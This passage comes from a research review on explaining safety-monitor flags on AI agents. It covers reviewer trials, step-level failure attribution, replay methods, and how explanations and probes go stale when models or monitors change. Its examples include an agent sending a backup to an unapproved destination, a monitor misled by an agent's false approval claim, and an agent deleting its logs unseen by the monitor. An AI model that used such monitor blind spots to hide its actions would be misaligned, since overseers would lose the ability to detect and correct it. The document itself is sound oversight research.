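| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.55 ± 0.20 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.16 |

No version of the explanation reliably made people more accurate, but the average-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Explanations didn't reliably save time either, and the zero-baseline version made a typical decision take 16% longer.

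These results don't rule out modest effects on accuracy. For the zero baseline, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.52. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that range would correspond to 62% to 78% with one. A change of eight percentage points in either direction would matter a great deal to a monitoring team.

The standard tests of faithfulness didn't predict which explanations people found clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the filtered conditional version had the best insertion score, yet people rated these two the most confusing. This doesn't discredit the tests, since an accurate account of a complicated model may well be confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such tests for debugging, not for predicting how an explanation will affect people. The zero baseline's lead is uncertain because deletion scores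 varied a lot between datasets. Picard and colleagues' proof also suggests that a deletion test that fills in zeros would favour this baseline anyway.

The explanations that raised participants' confidence weren't always accurate by their own definitions. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly, then compared the estimates with a slower, more exact calculation. The two agreed on the most important input only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, so the bar chart participants saw often had the wrong input at the top.

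Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of *automation bias*, in which people trust a machine's output too readily. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was wrong, which is consistent with automation bias, but the cases a model gets wrong may also be hard for people. Extra confidence does the most harm if it leads reviewers to skip a check they would otherwise have made, and the trial didn't measure that. According to *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), people feel surer of a prediction when the explanation matches what they already believe about causes, which may explain the extra confidence. A reviewer who expects thefts to involve access keys may find the explanation "credentials" convincing whether or not credentials caused the flag.

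Each case was a row of data with 6 to 54 inputs. A reviewer of an AI agent reads a long transcript, where finding the relevant passage may take most of the time, so explanations could be more useful for this task. They could also do more harm, by drawing attention away from an important passage that they omit.

### Earlier trials with fraud analysts

The finding that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy has precedents. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), four analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, rated a dashboard with SHAP explanations 5.6 out of 7 for usefulness on average. The study didn't test whether the dashboard improved their decisions. In the first experiment of *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), SHAP values made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort.

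*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) gave more encouraging results. Three professional analysts were right about 62% of payments when they saw only the data, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% when they saw an explanation as well. Explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. Half of the payments were also fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would see at work.

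Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through mistakes. They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. Each condition covered 500 payments:

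| What analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Revenue lost | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 | 9.5% | 49% |
| Data and score | 51 | 8.9% | 49% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67 | 9.7% | 38% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 | 11.6% | 39% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 56 | 9.0% | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 62 | 9.7% | 30% |

The score saved analysts time, but adding real explanations reduced that saving without improving their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with real explanations. Fake explanations didn't raise confidence, so the analysts could evidently tell them from real ones, but their results were not measurably better with the real ones.

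Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so even the fall from 49% to 38% in fraud caught could be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. In interviews afterwards, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions. Snowflake's reviewers similarly needed context.

In a trial with social media moderators, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that moderators often ignored generic explanations, while structured ones reduced their decision time by 7.4%.

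### Trials with people who review AI systems

No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether explanations help people review a monitor's flags on AI systems. In the closest study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company the records of tasks that a web-browsing agent had completed and asked them whether its answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One interface showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the evidence for each.

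Participants were right in 73% of cases with the basic interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. When they did catch an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the basic one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the basic one.

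The study had only 12 participants, so all these differences are uncertain. The interface may have contributed to the false confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even when the record was wrong. A monitor's explanation could mislead reviewers in the same way if it repeated an agent's claim that a user had approved a transfer.

Two other papers involve people judging flags, though neither isolates the effect of explanations. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), auditors confirm or dismiss flags that AI agents raise on a generative AI system's replies. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements with the help of AI judges. They rejected 153 of the 187 flags about pronunciation but accepted 75% of the flags about how a product looked, even though only 46% of the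 product judge's flags were correct in a separate test. The paper notes that the advertisements under review probably had more defects than those in the test, so the reviewers may have been right to accept more than 46% of the flags.

An AI company could run the missing trial on its own flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, the company would need about 470 reviews with explanations and 470 without. At 50 reviews a week, that would take about 19 weeks.

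It is harder to know which decisions were correct, since real flags don't come with a known right answer. The company could mix in staged runs, in which it knows whether the agent was stealing the keys or had permission to move them. These would have to be about as rare as real incidents, because two trials with the same fraud analysts led to different conclusions at fraud rates of 50% and 15%. Some reviewers should also get an explanation taken from a different flag. If they do as well as reviewers who get the right one, the explanation's content isn't helping.

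## Explaining flags on agents that act over many steps

A monitor for agents usually scores a *trajectory*, the ordered record of an agent's states, actions and observations in one run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t (such as its plan and memory), aₜ is the action it takes, and oₜ is what it observes afterwards. A flag on a trajectory may not be caused by any single input. Several steps can be harmful together even if each is harmless on its own, and an early mistake may do no damage until much later.

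### One run, three explanations

Suppose a company lets its agent send data only to destinations that a manager has approved. A user asks the agent to copy a customer backup to Northvault, an approved storage provider.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | A manager has approved Northvault |
| 2 | Looks up the upload address on an internal page | The page is out of date and gives the previous provider's address |
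| 3 | Fetches an access key | The key works |
| 4 | Checks that the backup is complete | It is |
| 5 | Uploads the backup to the address from step 2 | The previous provider accepts it |

The monitor flags the run after step 5. A ranking of words might put "access key", "customer backup" and "upload" at the top. All three would also appear in a run that sent the backup to Northvault, so they don't help a reviewer tell this run from a correct one.

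A ranking of steps might put step 5 first and step 3 second, because deleting either one from the transcript would lower the score more than deleting any other step. Step 2 would probably rank near the bottom, since the agent only read a page in that step. A team that relied on this ranking might restrict uploads and leave the outdated page in place.

An explanation of the broken constraint might read: "The agent may send data only to approved destinations. It broke this constraint at step 5 by using another provider's address when the approval covered only Northvault. The wrong address came from step 2." A reviewer can see from this what went wrong, and an engineer can trace the error to step 2 and fix it there.

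*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early mistake like this in a travel-planning run. At step 73, the agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the food and activity budget but did not fix the lodging total.

The order of events matters too. If a manager had approved the previous provider before step 5, the upload would have been within the rules. If the approval had come an hour after step 5, the transcript would contain the same events, but the agent would have broken the rules. A monitor that records only whether an approval exists can't distinguish these two runs, and neither can an attribution for its score.

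The constraint account correctly describes the run, but it may not explain why the monitor flagged it. If changing the address in the transcript to Northvault's hardly changes the score, the monitor was responding to something else, such as the access key, and would also have flagged a correct run, as Snowflake's monitor often did.

### Job adverts and airline bookings

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of agents' runs. They first used SHAP and LIME to explain two classifiers that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they perturbed the adverts to test stability, the rankings of important words had an average rank correlation of 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network.

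The researchers then collected agents' runs on two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent based on o4-mini handled 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. In AssistantBench, an agent based on GPT-4.1 handled 33 tasks that required browsing the web. GPT-5 read the record of each run, without access to the outcome, and marked whether the agent had violated each of six *rubrics*, or behavioural standards. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts success on the airline tasks from the six labels, and computed SHAP values for it.

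| Violation | Share of failed airline runs | Share of successful airline runs | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions didn't fit the task's goals | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Inconsistent tracking of state | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Didn't notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Didn't keep to a plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

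Inconsistent state tracking means that the agent's plan or memory no longer matches the actual situation. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this violation and 73.5% of the runs without it. The 49% reduction in the probability of success reported in the abstract is the relative drop, and the absolute drop is 36 percentage points.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, but that applying rubrics to the full record of a run consistently locates what went wrong.

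### What the comparison left out

In this study, GPT-5 reduced each run to six yes/no labels before anyone computed a SHAP value. The labels contained no information about steps, so neither SHAP nor any other explanation of the fitted model could have identified the step where a run failed. For the backup run, SHAP could at most have shown that the label "inconsistent tracking of state" lowered the predicted chance of success.

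The average SHAP values also don't show whether a label pushes the prediction toward success or failure. Incorrect tool use has almost the same value as inconsistent state tracking, yet agents succeeded more often in runs with incorrect tool use (70%) than in runs without it (57%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this label picks up minor mistakes that agents can recover from.

The rubric labels are also only correlated with failure. A hard task could cause both muddled state tracking and failure without either causing the other. The claim about locating failures depends on GPT-5 correctly identifying the steps where runs went wrong, which the study did not measure.

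The sample is also small. Judging by the percentages, GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 10 of 19 failed airline runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. If this label had nothing to do with success, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Assuming the six labels are independent, at least one would show such a gap by chance about 15% of the time.

Those counts imply 31 successes, but the paper's overview table gives 28. If the rubric analysis mistakenly counted three failures as successes, correcting the error would still leave inconsistent tracking more common in failed runs (45% to 59%) than in successful ones (11% to 21%).

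The AssistantBench results are weak evidence because the agent succeeded at only 2 of the 33 tasks. GPT-5 labeled 15 of the 31 failures, and neither success, as having a poor choice of tool. The paper treats this pattern as a sign of a decisive mistake, but if the label were unrelated to success, there would still be about a 29% chance that neither success had it.

Rubrics are still a sensible format for explaining a risk flag, because they connect the flag to a rule that a reviewer can check. *AgentDoG* (2026) labels unsafe runs by the source of the risk, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Its labelling prompt allows only one answer for each, which would be awkward for a run with two contributing mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that separately reports whether a source of risk is present and whether the run is unsafe, and can also name the unsafe step. For example,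 an agent that reads an outdated page but notices the problem has met a risk and handled it, so its run should be labelled safe.

### Explaining one action at a time

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that SHAP or LIME can be informative about a single step. They say the explanation should also include the actions available to the agent and the information it had, and that explaining the whole run requires a way to combine the steps.

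The agent's alternative actions play the same role as the baseline in an attribution. Suppose at step 2 the agent could have opened a newer page or asked the user for the address. It may have used the old page rather than the newer one because the old page came first in the search results, and rather than asking because the user had told it not to interrupt. Both explanations can be correct, and they suggest different fixes.

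*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores each earlier part of the trajectory by its influence on one chosen action. It then scores the sentences within the most influential parts. For the upload at step 5, this could lead an investigator to the line on the internal page that contained the wrong address.

The step that explains an agent's action depends on which aspect of the action the investigator asks about. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses a model to find the earliest step that committed the agent to that aspect, along with the chain of evidence from that step onwards. For example, if an agent uploaded a backup, asking why it did so leads to the request at step 1, while asking why it uploaded the backup to that particular place leads to step 2.

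### Asking a model to name the decisive step

The most common way to find where a run went wrong is to give a language model the transcript and ask it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original results were 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra named the exact step in 52.4% of short runs, which average 9 steps. The best result on longer runs, which average 29 steps, was 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but that appears to be only 11 of 28 runs.

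Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on small open models to pick out the faulty step. On the short runs, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found 47.6% of the faulty steps, while the model itself found 14.3% with the best prompt. The model's activations therefore contained information that was missing from its answers. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, so some of their advantage may come from learning how annotators choose a step.

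The original error is harder to find in longer runs. The 1,140 failed runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, and the error comes a median of 48 steps before the end. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of runs. Zhang and colleagues' own method found it in 24.1% and came within five steps of it in 37.4%.

Explaining a flag is even harder when information is missing. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one method's accuracy was 30% with the full record and 17% when it had only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system's configuration. A team that logs only an agent's outputs may therefore be unable to explain many of the flags on that agent.

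People often disagree about the right answer too. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found disagreement among experts in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. The paper recommends reporting several plausible steps with reasons for each.

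Studies also differ in how they define the step to blame. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error that went uncorrected, which would be step 2 in the backup run, while Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. If step 4 had checked the destination and missed the wrong address, Chen and colleagues would blame that step.

High accuracy can also come from a shortcut, such as always naming the last step as the decisive one. Naagarajan and Streif found that this was correct for 67% to 96% of failures in several sets of airline and retail runs from the same benchmark family that Chaduvula and colleagues used. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the benchmark's convention is to label the point where an agent gives up as the decisive step. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable.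 Among those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. When an agent is flagged for failing to do something, such as report an error, there may likewise be no decisive step.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. As with planted causes, the correct answer is known, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

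### Restarting the run from each step

Instead of asking a model where a run went wrong, researchers can restart the agent from different points and see how often it succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history hₜ, which contains everything up to and including step t. The loss at step t, and its share of the total loss in a failed run, are

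Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)  and  ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀)

The shares add up to 1. Here are invented values for the backup run, where success means that the backup goes to Northvault:

| Restart after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Step 2 accounts for 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%, of the loss. Step 5 accounts for the other 12.5%, because until then the agent still had a small chance of noticing the wrong address. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the loss and *erosion* if the loss is more spread out. Naming a single decisive step would be misleading for an eroded run.

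One study measured the chance of success at different steps in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. It compared the results with the steps that four OpenAI models had named as decisive. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models named, the measured chance of success didn't fall. Two of the models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

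The 66% is probably too high, because a small drop is easy to miss with about 16 restarts on each side of a step. The researchers also used 32 restarts at both ends of the decisive drop in only 13 of the 47 runs, so its location is uncertain in many of the others. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that even if three restarts all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63%.

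A more practical comparison is whether abandoning a run and starting afresh at the chosen point makes success more likely, which doesn't require finding the exact step. In a simulation based on the measured data, doing this at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, but doing it at the step a model had picked lowered it slightly.

### Changing one action

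*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can identify a mistake well enough to fix it. The model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. Software restores the environment to its state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there. The score is the success rate over five attempts with the new action minus the success rate over five attempts with the original action. Without that subtraction, the model would get credit for runs where the agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

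The tasks simulate office work at an online shop, such as issuing refunds. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others wasn't statistically significant. There were 5 failures that no model could repair. On these tasks, always choosing the last step reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement from 45.2 points to 28.1.

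In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the number from three to none.

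Replaying a run with one action changed shows where someone could have prevented the outcome, which may not be where the mistake began. In the backup run, the error came from step 2, but asking the user to confirm the address at step 5 would also have prevented the violation.

A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it. When models watched the same failing runs as they happened and could intervene once, GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

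### When replay gives the wrong answer

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent choose again at one step, without dictating the new action, and then continue. This makes responsibility hard to assign because the agent also remakes all its later choices. In the backup run, choosing again at either step 1 or step 2 gives an 80% chance of success, because either way the agent gets another try at finding the right address. Step 1 therefore looks just as responsible as step 2, although the agent did nothing wrong at step 1.

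Shah's solution is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, but which step that is can depend on how many reruns the team pays for. With 20 reruns per step, the 10% chance of success from step 3 onwards would be hard to distinguish from zero, so the team would probably pick step 2. With several hundred reruns, the 10% would be measurable, and the team would pick step 5.

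In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) instead keeps the random draws behind the later choices fixed, so that a step with no influence gets an effect of exactly zero. But in Mahale's four-step example, the decisive step also gets zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. The two approaches identified different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, while Mahale's finds the step whose own action made the difference, so anyone writing an explanation needs to state which they mean.

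When a failure requires two mistakes together, replaying one step at a time counts their joint effect twice, as word removal does. Shah therefore uses Shapley values to divide that effect among the steps. In a simulated example, the two responsible steps got 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step got about zero.

Replaying a run also requires restoring its environment. Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, even in isolated software containers. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools because rerunning a real agent could send a second email or issue a second refund. A company that wants to replay flagged runs therefore needs to record the agent's full inputs and the state of its tools at each step. Mahale points out that the right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026, but that the record-keeping duties for many high-risk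 systems don't take effect until December 2027.

Almost all of this work concerns failed tasks, which are different from risk flags. An agent can complete its task by breaking a rule, or fail without endangering anyone. To explain why an agent broke a rule, a team should rerun the agent and count how often it breaks the rule, but explaining the monitor's flag only requires scoring an edited transcript.

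### A packet for the reviewer

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation should come with its evidence and with checks on its reliability, a bundle they call a *Minimal Explanation Packet*. For the backup run, it might contain:

- *Explanation:* At step 5, the agent sent a customer backup to a destination that no manager had approved. It took the wrong address from an outdated page at step 2.
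- *Evidence:* the approval for Northvault, the outdated page, the upload log and the rule about destinations.
- *Check on the monitor:* Changing the address in the transcript to Northvault's lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.35. The threshold is 0.75.
- *Check on the agent:* In a test environment, 16 of 20 reruns from before step 2 sent the backup to Northvault. Only 2 of 20 reruns from after step 2 did.

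The check on the monitor shows that the destination affected the flag, and the check on the agent shows that step 2 contributed to the violation. An explanation could pass one check and fail the other. Where possible, the evidence should come from sources other than the agent's own account.

Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test whether these packets help reviewers make better decisions. A team could check every flag by scoring an edited transcript, which takes one more call to the monitor, but restarting an agent hundreds of times is practical only for the most serious cases.

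## Explanations that go out of date when the model, its use or the monitor changes

The explanation packet for the backup run describes one agent and one monitor at one time. If the company later replaces the model behind the agent, the reruns no longer show what the agent is likely to do. If it retrains the monitor, the fall from 0.88 to 0.35 no longer describes the monitor in use. *Drift* is the general name for such changes over time, and the part of an explanation that goes out of date depends on what has changed:

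| What changes | What goes out of date | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic: people give the deployment different work | The baseline, and the shares computed from it | The score and the flag |
| The monitored model: the company replaces it or trains it further | Probes, feature labels and reruns of the agent | Explanations of how a text monitor scored a given transcript |
| The monitor or its threshold | Explanations of old flags that someone computes with the new version | Explanations saved at the time |
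| The agent's behaviour, in a way the monitor's inputs don't record | The assumption that a low score means a low risk | The attributions, which may look the same as before |

### When the traffic changes

Suppose an organisation gives every agent a password manager, so that every run now handles credentials. In the three-fact example, a baseline drawn from current traffic then has credentials present and the other two facts absent. The flagged run's Shapley values change as follows:

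| Baseline | Baseline's score | Credentials (A) | Outgoing data (B) | Missing approval (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old traffic: no facts present | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Current traffic: credentials present | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Credentials are now in both the run and the baseline, so the explanation attributes the whole 0.50 to outgoing data. The monitor, the run, the score and the flag have not changed.

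In practice, the change would probably be gradual. If a proportion q of the reference runs handle credentials, and none of them sends data outside or lacks approval, the shares are

A: 0.45(1 − q)  and  B: 0.25(1 + q)

Outgoing data overtakes credentials as the top reason once q passes 2/7 (about 29%). A reviewer who compared the explanations of two identical runs, one from before that point and one from after, could easily conclude that the agent had changed its behavior.

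If the team keeps the old baseline, every explanation will still list credentials first, even though every harmless run now involves them too. The explanations will be accurate, but they won't help a reviewer see what was unusual about a flagged run.

Renewing the baseline solves this problem but hides how much the typical run has changed. An ordinary run now scores 0.30 instead of 0.10, and no share in any explanation accounts for the extra 0.20. A team that renews its baseline every month could therefore miss a slow rise in risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies established safety methods to AI companies' internal coding agents and warns that routine variation can gradually erode the calibration of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*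 (2026), this can happen when exceptions to permission rules accumulate, each of which seemed sensible at the time. Regular renewal would soon make all of these exceptions part of the baseline.

A new baseline can also hide a useful counterfactual explanation. Taking the credentials away would lower the flagged run's score to 0.20 and clear the flag. But a search that moves inputs to their baseline values can't find this change, because the new baseline already includes the credentials.

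*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that looks for broken inputs to advertising models by comparing each input's importance before and during a fault. The system uses a fixed baseline. Gradual and seasonal changes in use affect some inputs more than others, so a baseline that changed with the data could lead the system to identify the wrong input.

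A reviewer clearing one flag has a different need, and a team can meet both needs by explaining the score in two steps. The score rises by 0.20 from the old baseline to today's typical run, all of it from credentials. It rises by another 0.60 from the typical run to the flagged one, 0.50 from outgoing data and 0.10 from missing approval.

### When the monitored model changes

A text classifier gives the same transcript the same score whichever model wrote it, so existing explanations of its scores stay accurate. However, the idea of normal behaviour behind the monitor's rules does go out of date. Help Net Security reports that after a company swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with the old one until someone updates the rules. A surge of flags may then mean only that the new model works differently. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder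 to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives reviewers less reasoning to use when explaining a flag.

Probes depend on the model much more closely, because further training can change how its activations represent things. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models, and ran the same probes again. *Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one test in seven with an AUC below 0.70.

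The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on those models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had mainly changed the direction that a probe has to read.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more reassuring result from four base models. Each had two successors, a chat model and a model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUC of the probes trained on the base models changed by no more than 0.027 on the main set of prompts.

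Part of the difference may come from what the probes detect. Duan's least stable probe, for personal information, had a big drop in 57% of tests. The most stable had a big drop in only 8%, and it used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main test. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even on those prompts, probes for a model with 3 billion parameters lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after fine-tuning on refusals.

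The flags can change even when AUC doesn't, because AUC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Tsatsos also ran the probes, at their default threshold, on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the models trained from reasoning outputs. The prompts, probes and threshold were the same, so the change of model explains the extra flags, and a reader couldn't work that out from the wording of the prompts.

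Feature labels need checking too, because an autoencoder also learns from one model's activations. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version, while the same kind of transfer worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns. A feature labelled "credentials" might start responding to configuration files in general. The label would then give the reviewer a false reason for the flag, even if the feature's contribution to the score were calculated correctly.

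The features may also account for less of the score than before. In the earlier example, they made up 1.5 of the probe's score of 2.0. Suppose the same run still scores 2.0 after an update, but the features make up only 0.6 of it. The monitor would still flag the run, though the features would no longer explain most of its score.

After any fine-tuning, a team should remeasure the probe's error rates at the threshold in use, recalculate how much of the score the features leave unexplained, and relabel the features from texts that the new model has processed. The team should also repeat any experiments that removed a feature to see what the agent would do, because they were run on the old model.

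Duan found a cheaper repair than training a new probe. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix M that turns the new model's activations, h′, into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores Mh′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC or getting it back above 0.70. It also changes what an explanation has to describe, because

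w·(Mh′) = (Mᵀw)·h′

The probe's weights on the new activations are Mᵀw. An explanation computed by multiplying the new activations by the old weights, w, would describe a different probe from the one in use.

### When the monitor changes

Teams retrain their monitors, rewrite their reviewers' instructions and move their thresholds, but they may still have to explain flags from before the change. Running the current monitor on an old case can produce a convincing wrong answer. Suppose a team replaces the three-fact monitor with this one:

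score = 0.10 + 0.60A + 0.10B + 0.10C

The flagged run still scores 0.90 under the new formula. Without the outgoing data, it would score 0.80 and stay flagged, whereas it would have scored 0.40 under the formula that raised the flag. An investigator who checked only that the scores matched would have no reason to doubt the new explanation.

Retraining a model can change which inputs matter. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alert at Google in October 2019 about a model that recommended content to billions of users. A change of infrastructure had left one input missing in many cases, so that input had suddenly lost importance and the model's accuracy had fallen. After an engineer retrained the model, two other inputs became more important and the accuracy recovered. Using the retrained model to explain a recommendation made before the retraining would have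 overstated the importance of those two inputs.

To explain an old flag correctly, an organisation needs to have saved:

- the case exactly as the monitor read it, including any tool results and instructions in its context;
- the versions of the monitored model and the monitor, and the full instructions and settings of any language-model reviewer;
- the score, the threshold and the reason for the threshold, along with that week's cut-off if the threshold came from a review budget;
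- the route the case took through a chain of monitors;
- the baseline's reference runs, the attribution method and its random seed;
- the reviewer's original verdict and reasons, with any reasoning it wrote before them.

A version number is of little use if the company has deleted that version or a supplier has withdrawn it. Even if the right version is available, rerunning a language-model reviewer may not reproduce what it wrote, because it can give different answers to the same prompt.

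For a probe, the team can either save the activations or keep the old model and recompute them from the text. If one layer has 4,096 activations per token, at two bytes each, saving them takes about 8 kilobytes per token, or 0.8 gigabytes for a transcript of 100,000 tokens. If the probe averages over tokens, the team can recompute the score from a saved average, but not the feature contributions.

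The records should also cover rules the team has removed. Help Net Security reports that teams tend to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Without a record of these removals, a later fall in flags could look like an improvement in the agent.

### When the monitor doesn't record the new behaviour

Suppose the agent starts deleting its logs at the end of some runs. The three-fact monitor doesn't record deletions, so a run with all three facts true still scores 0.90 and a run with none true still scores 0.10, whether or not the agent deleted anything. The Shapley values don't change either. These attributions are still faithful, because the monitor responds to its inputs as it did before, but they aren't evidence that the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

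Taly and Sato give an extreme example of unchanged attributions. The right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model repeats the first input. It is always right on the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in use, where the second input is always 1. The second input's share is zero throughout because the model doesn't use it, and the first input's shares don't change either.

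New behaviour of this kind does occur in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Wider monitoring helps with some of these failures, since monitors can catch misbehaviour only in the traffic they cover (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). But even a monitor that covers every run will miss log deletion if the deletion doesn't appear in its inputs.

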